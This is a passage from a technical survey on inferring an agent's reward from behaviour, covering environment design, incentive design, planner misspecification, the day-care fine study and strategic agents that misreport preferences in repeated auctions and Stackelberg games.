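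Measuring the set by its volume therefore amounts to assuming that all rewards within the bounds were equally likely to begin with. Amin and Singh allow any other probability distribution instead. An experimenter who thought all gaps were equally likely would start at 1 after all.

### Why looking one step ahead is nearly enough

Greedy rules can fail when experiments are useful only in combination. Amin and Singh's rule avoids this because its experiments have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Each observation rules out a fixed set of rewards, some of which earlier observations may have already ruled out. So it never removes more volume late in the series than it would have earlier.

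We can compare the greedy rule with the best possible plan of n experiments, chosen with unlimited lookahead. Let OPT be the volume that this plan is sure to remove, whatever the agent's reward. If the greedy experimenter has so far removed L less than OPT, where L > 0, then some environment will remove at least L/n more, even if the agent gives the least informative answer.

Imagine that this were false. Every environment would then have some possible answer that removes less than L/n. If the agent gave those answers in the n environments of the best plan, diminishing returns would limit their combined effect to less than n × L/n = L. But the best plan is sure to make up the whole shortfall, so this is a contradiction. (If no single reward could explain all those answers, they would together rule out everything, which also makes up the shortfall.)

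Each greedy experiment therefore reduces the shortfall to at most 1 − 1/n of what it was. After B experiments the shortfall is at most OPT × e^(−B/n). If V is the volume of all rewards within the bounds, the greedy rule comes within ε of the best plan after

B = n ln(V/ε)

experiments. With V = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 4.6 times as many as the best plan uses. The result also holds when the experimenter sees only stretches of behaviour instead of whole policies.

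Volume is an even poorer measure of what remains unknown when there are many states. With 100 states, a consistent set with 1% of the original volume could still be a box that covers 95.5% of the original range in every direction, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. Halving the range in every direction would require ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes B about 69n. The guarantee also compares the greedy rule only with other plans that use the same environments, and no such plan can distinguish two candidate rewards if none of the environments does.

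### The rule in simulated mazes

Amin and Singh tested the rule on the 10 by 10 mazes described earlier, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. This time the agent went through up to 25 mazes in a row.

The researchers could not apply the rule exactly, because there are too many possible mazes and rewards to check. In each round they drew 10 random mazes and 1,000 random rewards from the consistent set, and chose the best maze by counting how many of the sampled rewards each answer would rule out. They compared this with two ways of choosing mazes at random. One included each wall with probability one half. The other also varied the density of walls from row to row and column to column, which sometimes left a whole row nearly open.

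The table shows the error on the worst square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the experimenter chose the mazes | Number of mazes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One maze, best result of all those tried | 1 | More than 5 |
| At random, the better of the two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement over a single maze came from using many mazes, even random ones. But an error of 0.97 is about as large as overlooking a square worth 1. In a typical run, the greedy rule's error was small enough to tell squares worth 1 from worthless ones. It was also still falling after 25 mazes, while the error of the random methods appeared to have levelled off. Amin and Singh suggest that by then there may have been nothing more to learn from typical random mazes.

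The improvement came from choosing among only 10 mazes per round, so an experimenter may not need a long list of options to benefit.

After the last maze, the researchers still had to pick one reward from those consistent with the agent's policies. They used a version of Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, which penalises large rewards. When they set the penalty too high, they got the zero reward. With lower penalties, the results were similar to those in the table. The agents were again perfectly rational and their whole policies were visible, so identifying a real agent's reward would probably take more rounds.

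### When somebody else chooses the tasks

Sometimes the learner cannot choose its tasks. In Amin, Jiang and Singh's second setting, the environment and the task reward are both set for it, possibly in the least helpful way. In each task, the learner proposes a policy on the person's behalf. If that policy is worse than the person's own by more than ε, the learner has made a mistake, and the person shows it what they would have done. The learner tries to limit the number of mistakes.

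The learner's method resembles the centroid rule for policy teaching. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward it has not ruled out, and acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. When it makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than its own under the true reward but no better under the reward at the centre. This rules out the centre and everything on one side of a flat boundary through it. The learner then replaces its ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the remaining half.

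With d unknown numbers, each mistake reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

which is on the order of d² log(d/ε). With 16 unknown numbers and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 4,000. Each mistake is certain to remove only about 3% of the volume in this case, compared with at least 37% for the centroid rule, but the new ellipsoid is much easier to compute than a centroid.

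When nature chooses the tasks, any method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case. Nature can choose tasks that each test only one of the d unknown numbers, and set the task reward so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. Each demonstration then halves the range of only that number. A learner that chooses its own tasks can halve all the ranges at once, so its bound doesn't depend on d.

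A learner can make few mistakes without having found the reward. If nature repeats the same task forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it will learn nothing else. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that once no possible task could cause the learner to make a mistake, the centre of its ellipsoid is within ε of the true reward in every state, up to the added constant. But a learner that can't choose its tasks can't bring this about.

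They also consider a learner that can choose the task rewards but not the environment, like an experimenter who can only offer payments. Whether it can identify the reward depends on how much the person's policies differ in the states they visit. Each policy can be described by a list of its expected discounted visits to each state. If these lists vary in every direction, some sequence of about d² log(d/ε) task rewards leads the learner to the true reward. The less they vary in some direction, the larger the remaining error can be. In the earlier worker example, the lists don't vary in one direction, because every visit to the office adds exactly one later visit home.

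When a person demonstrates a single run instead of a whole policy, restarting the task from the beginning may never lead to the situation in which the learner went wrong. Amin, Jiang and Singh therefore have the person take over from the state where the mistake happened. The learner combines several such runs before it updates, because each run's outcome depends partly on chance. This raises the bound on mistakes by a factor of about 1/ε².

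### Telling a few types apart

The experimenter often already has a short list of possible agent types. For example, an organisation that monitors its computer network may only want to know whether a user is an employee or an intruder. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) choose payments that make such types behave as differently as possible. Payments more often serve to steer agents. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) use them to coordinate several agents whose decision problems are already known.

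Wei, Shi and colleagues assume softmax agents with a known temperature. For such agents, payments are useful mainly because data are limited. Suppose an agent with a temperature of 1 prefers one option to another by a reward gap of either 5 or 6. It will take the worse option about 7 times in 1,000 if the gap is 5 and about 2.5 times if it is 6, so the observer would need many choices to tell which gap is right. If the experimenter pays 5.5 for the worse option, the agent takes it 62% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second. If the true gap is 5, the payment makes each choice provide about 50 times as much evidence on average, measured by the log-likelihood ratio between the two gaps.

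Wei and colleagues maximise this same measure over whole paths when the observer sees everything and there are only two types. They tested it on an 8 by 8 grid where reaching the far corner was worth 1 to one type and 0.5 to the other. A larger payment budget made the two types' behaviour more different, though the gain levelled off. Longer observations made it easier to identify the type.

Their general method allows for an observer who sees the agent only through imperfect sensors. The types may differ in their rewards, in their discount factors or in how reliably their actions succeed. The experimenter announces one set of payments x for everybody and chooses it to minimise

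H(type | observations) + λh(x).

The first term is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the observer expects to be about the type after watching the agent. It is 0 if the observer will be certain and log₂ N if N types will still be equally likely. The second term is the cost of the payments, h(x), times a weight λ for how much the experimenter cares about cost. The types may value the same payment differently, which a later section discusses.

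The algorithm starts with no payments and improves them in small steps. A small change in the payments changes the agent's Q-values, which change its choices and therefore what the sensors are likely to detect. Because a softmax agent's choices change smoothly, the algorithm can use calculus to find each payment's effect on the entropy. It adjusts all the payments together in the direction that reduces the total fastest, and repeats this until the total stops falling. There are too many possible sequences of observations to list, so it estimates the effects from a sample. The result is a local optimum, so a very different set of payments might do better.

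The main experiment in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had five equally likely types of agent on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 obstacles and 12 red and yellow flags. The types valued the two colours differently, lost different amounts for each step and slipped off course with different probabilities. Twelve sensors each covered part of the grid and missed an agent in range 5% of the time. The experimenter could pay for any action in 20 randomly chosen squares, so there were 80 payments to set.

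| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (at most 2.32 bits) | 2.05 | 0.87 |
| Types correctly identified | 28.7% | 57.1% |

Without payments, the observer did little better than the 20% expected by chance, mainly because three of the five types produced similar sensor readings. An entropy of 0.87 bits is roughly the uncertainty between two types. The observer guessed each type with the probability it assigned to that type, so always naming the most probable type should give a higher success rate.

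The payments added up to 5.26, weighted by λ = 0.1. This total includes every payment offered, even those the agent would never collect. An experimenter who pays only for the actions the agent takes might therefore prefer a different design, with large payments for actions that few types ever take.

The method finds the most likely type on a list, which is a much easier problem than identifying a reward. If the agent's true reward isn't on the list, the experimenter will still favour one of the listed types, perhaps with great confidence. The experimenter also computes the payments once, before observing anything. With several rounds, the experimenter could update the probabilities of the types after each one and design new payments for those that remain plausible.

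### Choosing by the cost of being wrong

Entropy and volume count all uncertainty equally, even uncertainty about places the agent would never go. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) instead chooses environments by how badly the learner would do in them. This suits a learner that will later act on the reward it infers.

The learner assigns a probability to each candidate reward. For each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is how much less reward the policy earns on average than a learner who knew the true reward would. It then asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment where this lowest regret is largest. After the demonstration, it updates its probabilities, assuming that the expert is a softmax agent, and chooses again.

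Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with mazes that contain three goals and some squares of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal and avoids the lava. In a fixed maze, the learner would see the expert reach the same goal every time and never find out about the other two. When the learner chose a new maze after each demonstration, three mazes were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava.

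A maze that nobody can solve has regret close to zero, because knowing the reward wouldn't help anyone there. The learner therefore avoids wasting the expert's time on impossible tasks, even though the rule doesn't explicitly exclude them.

If the agent is perfectly rational, an experiment with positive regret is also certain to rule out at least one candidate reward, because any policy the agent follows will be suboptimal under some candidate. If the regret is zero, some policy is optimal under every candidate, and an agent that follows it rules out none of them.

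The learner can also use the rule to decide when to stop. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the regret is zero in every available environment, optimizing the average of the candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in each one, even if many different rewards still fit the observations.

Finding the environment with the highest regret can be difficult. If the experimenter can set the transitions in each state separately, a modified standard planning algorithm efficiently finds an approximate answer. Otherwise, the learner has to simulate a sample of environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed one version of the method for small problems and another for large or continuous ones, and tested them in mazes and simulated physical control tasks. They report that choosing the environments made learning from demonstrations more efficient and the inferred rewards more robust to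 changes in the environment.

A learner may choose different experiments depending on whether it minimises regret or entropy. Suppose one environment would settle a question on which the learner is already 99% sure, but where a wrong answer would lose 100 units of reward. A second would settle a question on which the learner is 50% sure, and where a wrong answer would lose 1 unit. The expected regret is 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the first environment and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the second, so a learner that minimises regret runs the first. But the first is expected to provide only 0.08 bits of information and the second 1 bit, so an experimenter who wants to know the reward for its own sake should run the second.

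## When the agent's way of choosing is unknown too

The methods so far assume that the experimenter knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. They assume either that it always picks the best action or that it makes mistakes in a known softmax pattern. People don't reliably do either, because they forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. An observer therefore has to infer both the person's reward and their planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into a policy.

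*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy does not split uniquely into a planner and a reward. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward, even from seeing the whole policy.

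### Five explanations of one policy

In the two-room example, the agent moves from A to B and stays there. The table shows five combinations of planner and reward that produce this policy.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises its total reward | 1 for staying in B |
| Minimises its total reward | −1 for staying in B |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving A and 1 for staying in B |
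| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving A and −1 for staying in B |
| Habit: does the same thing whatever its reward | Anything, including zero |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the greedy, anti-greedy and habitual agents for any policy. The greedy agent's reward is 1 for each action the policy chooses and 0 for every other action, and the anti-greedy agent's reward is the negative of that.

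They also show that every explanation has an opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with the reward R, because the two changes of sign cancel. The minimiser in the table is the opposite of the maximiser. Its reward penalises being in B, and it chooses the policy that earns the least reward.

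Watching the agent in other environments doesn't help. Amin and Singh's experimenter could recover a state reward by building suitable environments, but only because the experimenter knew the agent was rational. In every environment, an agent that minimises the total of −R behaves exactly like one that maximises the total of R. A habit can also fit any set of observations, since it may assign a different policy to each environment.

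This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, if the reward could be anything between −1 and 1, every policy has a regret, or shortfall from the best policy, of at least half the maximum regret under some possible reward. Suppose the gap in value between the best and worst policies is largest under the reward R, where it equals M. A policy in the lower half of this range has a regret of at least M/2 under R. A policy in the upper half has a regret of at least M/2 under −R, which turns the worst policy into the best one. An observer who can't rule out either R or −R therefore can't choose a policy that is guaranteed to have a regret below M/2.

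### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule is called Occam's razor, and the title of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper refers to it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.

Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The habitual, greedy and anti-greedy explanations come close to this minimum, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. A preference for simplicity therefore favours explanations that merely restate the behaviour. It also can't be used to choose between an explanation and its opposite, because reversing both signs adds only a few characters to the program.

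A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The proof therefore covers only languages in which short programs can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the true explanation. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple doesn't either, because each of the three constructed explanations has at least one very simple part.

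Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is much more complicated than these. One reason is that a realistic planner needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when they hear an argument.

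If this conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from the truth. Even if it is wrong, the observer still couldn't tell whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

### Paying an agent that may want the opposite

Payments can distinguish some of these agents. Suppose the experimenter offers 0.6 for each step the agent stays in A, and every agent adds the payment to its reward at face value. The maximiser stays in A, because its switching point is 0.5. The minimiser wants the lowest possible total, so the payment makes A less attractive and it goes to B as before. No payment will keep it in A, but a fine of more than 0.5 will. In general, minimising −R + Δ is the same as maximising R − Δ, so the minimiser responds to a payment as the maximiser would respond to a fine of the same size.

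The greedy agent in the table switches to staying in A at a payment of 1, while the maximiser switches at 0.5. If the greedy agent's reward for leaving A were only 0.5, both would switch at the same point. The experimenter could then tell them apart by also paying 1 for each step the agent stays in B. This doubles the value of B to the maximiser, so its switching point in A rises to 1. The greedy agent considers only its next reward, so it still switches at 0.5.

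The same test measures a far-sighted agent's discount factor, γ. Each extra unit paid for staying in B raises the switching point in A by γ, whether the agent likes being in B or likes going there.

These tests work because the experimenter knows how the agents value the payments. But a minimiser that hates being in B might also hate being paid. If it values a payment of Δ at −Δ, its reward becomes −R − Δ. Minimising this is the same as maximising R + Δ, so the agent again behaves exactly like the maximiser, whatever the experimenter offers.

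Payments measure a reward only in units of the payment. If the agent values a payment of Δ at kΔ, the experimenter needs the size of k to find the scale of the reward, and the sign of k to know whether the agent wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. No series of payments can confirm that k is positive, though it is usually safe to assume that people want money.

Wei and colleagues allow this valuation to differ between types of agent. Type i values the public payment x at g_i(x), with face value as the special case g_i(x) = x. Knowing these valuations can help the experimenter identify the type, because two types with the same reward may respond differently to the same offer. If the experimenter doesn't know them, a difference in valuation can look like a difference in reward.

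The agent may also not value payments in proportion to their size. Suppose it values a payment at its square root and switches at a payment of 0.5 in one room and 1.5 in the other. An experimenter who assumes that value is proportional to payment would conclude that one margin is three times the other, when the true ratio is about 1.7.

Even if every payment counts at face value, the experimenter may be unable to identify the reward if the planner is unrestricted. For example, the planner might add a fixed bonus to certain actions and then maximise the total. An agent with this planner and a reward of R minus the bonus will behave like a maximiser of R, whatever the experimenter pays and however the environment changes. Because the bonus could be anything, the agent's behaviour is consistent with any reward.

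For example, the payment needed to make a smoker skip a cigarette may measure how much they want it, or the strength of a compulsion they would rather not have. Somebody who only wants to predict how much the person smokes can ignore the difference, but a doctor deciding whether to help them quit has to consider it.

### The fine that made parents later

An experimenter who offers a payment may also change what the agent wants or believes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least 10 minutes late, while the other four had no fine. At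 the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres, fined in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres, never fined | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The two groups did not differ significantly before the fine. Once the fine began, lateness rose for a few weeks in the centres that charged it, settled at about twice its old level and stayed there after the fine ended.

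An experimenter who assumed that parents subtract the fine from their reward would find no reward that explains the increase in lateness. Lateness didn't fall back once the fine ended, so a liking for paying fines wouldn't explain the pattern either. Something more lasting than the fine must have changed, because parents were late more often after the fine than before it, though the fine was zero both times. No fixed reward and planner can explain that difference if parents respond only to the current fine.

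In one of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations, the parents learned how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract did not specify a penalty, so they may have feared a severe one, such as the centre expelling their child. When the centre introduced only a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. On this reading, the parents' beliefs about the consequences changed, but their preferences did not.

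The other explanation is that the fine changed what being late meant to parents. At first, they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, so they no longer felt guilty. To explain why lateness stayed high, the researchers have to add a social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". This reading treats guilt as a part of the parents' reward that the fine removed.

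The data can't show which of the two is right. Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini gives some support to the second. People answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee, and a group also promised 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than a group offered only the flat fee. This suggests that a small payment can change how people see a task.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it was significantly higher still after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before. These results are also consistent with both explanations. Later studies in other settings have not always found that fines backfire, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

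A different experiment could distinguish between the explanations. The centres could first tell parents that the penalty for lateness would never be worse than a small fine, wait for their behaviour to settle, and then introduce the fine. Lateness should now fall if the parents had only lacked information, but still rise if the fine removes their guilt.

The study also suggests that experimenters who use payments should withdraw them after each series of offers and check whether the agent returns to its original policy. If it doesn't, its reward or beliefs may have changed, and the constraints from earlier rounds may not apply to its current reward.

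### What a wrong planner does to the inferred reward

Observers usually have to assume a planner and hope it is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the assumed planner are harmless.

Assuming that the agent chooses by softmax is fairly safe if the observer only needs to know which policies are optimal. The agent can make mistakes in any pattern, as long as it takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The observer then infers the highest Q-values for the most frequent actions, which are the best ones. But if the inferred reward also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature, which only changes the reward's scale. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, no error is harmless, because the observer takes every mistake to be something the agent wanted.

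A wrong discount factor can lead the observer to the wrong kind of agent. In the two-room example, suppose the agent likes being in B and has a discount factor of 0.6. Staying in A for one step costs it 0.6, and leaving B costs it 1.6. An observer who believes that the discount factor is 0.4 will look for a reward that gives the same margins. The reward of the agent that likes going to B, 1 for leaving A and −2 for leaving B, fits exactly:

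- Leaving A is worth 1, and staying for one more step is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the margin is 0.6.
- Staying in B is worth 0, and leaving is worth −2 + 0.4 × 1 = −1.6, so the margin is 1.6.

The true explanation, that the agent is rewarded only for staying in B, no longer fits. If that reward is r, a discount factor of 0.4 implies margins of 0.4r and 1.4r, and no value of r makes these 0.6 and 1.6. The observer would therefore reject every explanation in which only staying in B is rewarded, and would wrongly predict that the agent keeps pushing at a locked door.

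In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they are opposites. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The same is true of errors in the assumed transitions if the reward can depend on the next state.

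These are worst-case results. Like the earlier result on transfer to new environments, they depend on very large rewards that nearly cancel, so a small error can do less harm if the observer can rule out such rewards.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed policy can cause a large error in the reward. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice. They report more encouraging results from Chan and colleagues, whose experiments used models from behavioural psychology. Wrong planners caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planners became more accurate.

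### Learning about the planner

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to get a more accurate planner. Researchers can add known human biases by hand, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future, or they can learn the planner from data.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the two in separate steps, but concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties. It also needs information beyond the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention early work that assumed the planner was close to a softmax planner, or trained the planner on examples with known rewards.

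An experimenter could create such examples with payments so large that the agent's own reward hardly matters. Suppose the two-room agent gets 100 for each step it stays in A and 150 for each step it stays in B. If it starts in A, it should move to B if its discount factor is above about 0.67 and stay put if it is below. Its own reward of 1 for staying in B barely changes this threshold. However, people may plan more carefully when the stakes are high, and a large payment can outweigh a compulsion as well as a desire.

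The experimenter can test an assumed planner with smaller payments, using some to measure the reward and the rest to check the model's predictions, as with the softmax agent. For example, the observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.4 could pay the agent 1 for each step it stays in B. The observer would then predict that the agent will stay in A for any payment above 1.0, but the agent will require 1.2. Such tests can expose a false model when it predicts different behaviour. They can't detect the minimiser that hates being paid, or distinguish a compulsion from a desire, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour in every experiment.

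Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or planner, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. They hope to find a small set of these assumptions that would let the observer infer the rest from data.

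Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, openly assume that the agent is competent. Suppose doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the records leave out blood pressure. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, it may seem that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The records fit equally well with doctors who choose correctly using unrecorded information. Benac and colleagues therefore calculate how little missing information would make the doctors' choices look optimal. Somebody who trusted the records more than the doctors would conclude from the same data that the doctors make mistakes.

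Observing how the agent reaches its decisions may also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are opposites, but an observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which one she has. This works only if the observer can tell what each part of her reasoning refers to, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with clearly named variables.

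If an agent is still learning and gets better with practice, each of its policies should earn at least as much of its reward as the one before. This constrains the reward even if none of the policies is optimal. Watching the agent practice may also help the observer tell its mistakes from its goals. A child who takes a wrong turn on the way home will probably stop doing so after a few days, while one who likes the longer route will keep taking it. But the observer has to assume that practice brings the agent closer to what it wants, because an agent that hates being in B and gets steadily worse at avoiding it would go through the same sequence of policies as one that likes B and gets steadily better at reaching it.

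## When the agent anticipates the experiment

An agent that knows its answers will affect later offers may have a reason to answer falsely. The methods described so far assume that the agent responds only to the current payment. Without that assumption, a refusal can mean either that the payment is too low or that the agent is holding out for a better one.

### Refusing 2 to get 6

Suppose the two-room agent starts each round in B and gets 1 for each step in B and nothing in A. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in B is worth 2. If the experimenter offers x for each step in A, moving to A and staying there is worth 1 + x. An agent that considers only the current round therefore moves to A whenever x is greater than 1.

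The experimenter plans two rounds and offers 2 in the first. The second offer is 2 again if the agent accepts and 6 if it refuses. Let β be the agent's discount factor between rounds, while γ still applies to steps within a round.

| What the agent does | Value of round 1 | Value of round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 2 both times | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3β |
| Refuses 2, then accepts 6 | 2 | 7 | 2 + 7β |

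Refusing is better if β is above 1/4, because the agent gives up 1 now to gain 4 in the next round.

An experimenter who takes these answers at face value concludes that the gap between the rooms' rewards is between 2 and 6. The middle of that range is 4, four times the true gap. The experimenter can't see the error in the answers, because an agent that ignored the future and had a gap of 4 would have given the same two. The experimenter would therefore wrongly predict that the agent will turn down a final offer of 1.5.

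Treating β as another unknown avoids the false conclusion but leaves very little information about the gap. An agent with a gap g below 2 refuses the first offer whenever β is above (2 − g)/4. If β could be more than 1/2, even an agent with no preference between the rooms might refuse, so the two answers show only that the gap is at most 6.

Trying to identify the reward also gives the agent more reason to lie. After the agent accepts 2, an experimenter who wants to know the exact gap would next offer less, such as 1. That offer is worth nothing extra to this agent, so honesty gives it only 3 + 2β, and refusing 2 is better for any β above 1/5.

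### Lies that fit together

Contradictory answers can reveal that a model of the agent is wrong, but a strategic agent can avoid contradicting itself by choosing a false reward and always answering as if it were the true one. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies this in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader has to learn the follower's payoffs from those responses.

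One of their examples amounts to dividing a sum of 1. The leader decides how much to keep, and the follower either takes the rest or falls back on an alternative worth, say, 0.1. A leader who knows this keeps 0.9. If the follower consistently acts as though its alternative were worth 0.9, the leader learns to keep only 0.1.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can always efficiently compute false payoffs that bring it arbitrarily close to the best outcome any deception could achieve. The follower's answers look like those of an honest follower with different payoffs. The leader's only protection is that she never settles for less than she could guarantee herself whatever the follower did. The result covers only the outcome on which the leader finally settles, not what the follower loses by giving false answers along the way. That loss limits lying in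 the two-round example.

### Why a patient agent can still be taught

Zhang and Parkes remark without proof that a forward-looking agent may misrepresent its preferences, but that a simple rule can still teach it the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the target is achievable with the payments available. Zhang and colleagues describe the case where the experimenter cares only about reaching the target and the agent prefers any offer to none. The agent may try to influence the offers, but it doesn't want the experimenter to give up, because the payments would then stop. If it cares enough about future payments, it eventually does what the experimenter wants.

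This succeeds at teaching but does not identify the reward. In the two-round example, the patient agent ends up in room A, as the experimenter intended, but an agent with a gap of 4 would too. The experimenter has reached the target with a false estimate of the reward and is paying 6, when anything above 1 would have been enough. A patient agent is easier to teach because it wants to keep receiving payments, but its reward is harder to identify because it has more to gain from raising them.

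### What a seller can learn from a strategic buyer

Research on repeated auctions shows how much patience matters. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round at a posted price. The buyer knows what the item is worth to her, and the seller has to learn it from which prices she accepts. This is like the payment experiment, except that the buyer wants low prices, whereas the agent wants high payments.

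A standard learning algorithm does badly here. If the buyer refuses everything above a tiny price, the algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and settles on the tiny one, which is the best price given the buyer's actual answers. According to *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014), even one lie can lead a seller who expects honest answers into offering a price below half of the buyer's true value.

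Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They assume the buyer knows the seller's algorithm and plans the best response to it. The loss depends on the buyer's horizon H, the sum of the weights she gives to all rounds. With a discount factor of β and many rounds, H is about 1/(1 − β), or 10 when β is 0.9 and 100 when β is 0.99.

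One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal. Because refusing lowers the price only slightly, an impatient buyer soon prefers to buy and never refuses again. The table compares this algorithm with a later method, described below, for a buyer whose value stays the same over T rounds. The first two rows omit constant factors.

| Seller's method | Seller's loss |
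|---|---|
| Small price cuts after each refusal | At most H√T |
| Cautious binary search with delays | At most log T + H log H |
| Any method, against some buyer | At least H/12 |

The last row, also from Amin and colleagues, means that no seller can do well against a buyer who doesn't discount at all. The buyer's horizon equals the number of rounds, so over 10,000 rounds the seller can lose at least 833 times the largest value an item could have. In effect, the buyer looks at the whole series of offers and chooses which value to imitate. The seller can do no better than to run a separate one-round sale each time and ignore her earlier answers.

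This lower bound concerns the seller's revenue and doesn't limit how much the seller can learn about the buyer's values. Amin and colleagues point out that if the prices are random and don't depend on earlier answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller quickly learns her values. But the seller can't use that knowledge to charge her more. An experimenter who only wants to know the reward can therefore succeed even with a perfectly patient agent, provided the agent believes that its answers won't affect later offers.

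### Using the answers late

An experimenter who does want to act on the answers can delay doing so. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show that a long enough delay makes a discounting agent answer almost honestly. If the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, everything that happens from D rounds onwards is worth at most β^D/(1 − β) to it today. When the experimenter ignores each answer for D rounds, a lie can't gain more than that. The gain is at most ε if

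D = H ln(H/ε),

rounded up. For ε = 0.01, the delay is 11 rounds when β is 0.5, 70 when β is 0.9 and 922 when β is 0.99.

In the room example, suppose refusing an offer of 2 raises a single offer to 6, but only 14 rounds later. An agent with a β of 0.9 values that increase of 4 at about 0.92 now. It accepts the 2 because 0.92 is less than the 1 it gives up by refusing.

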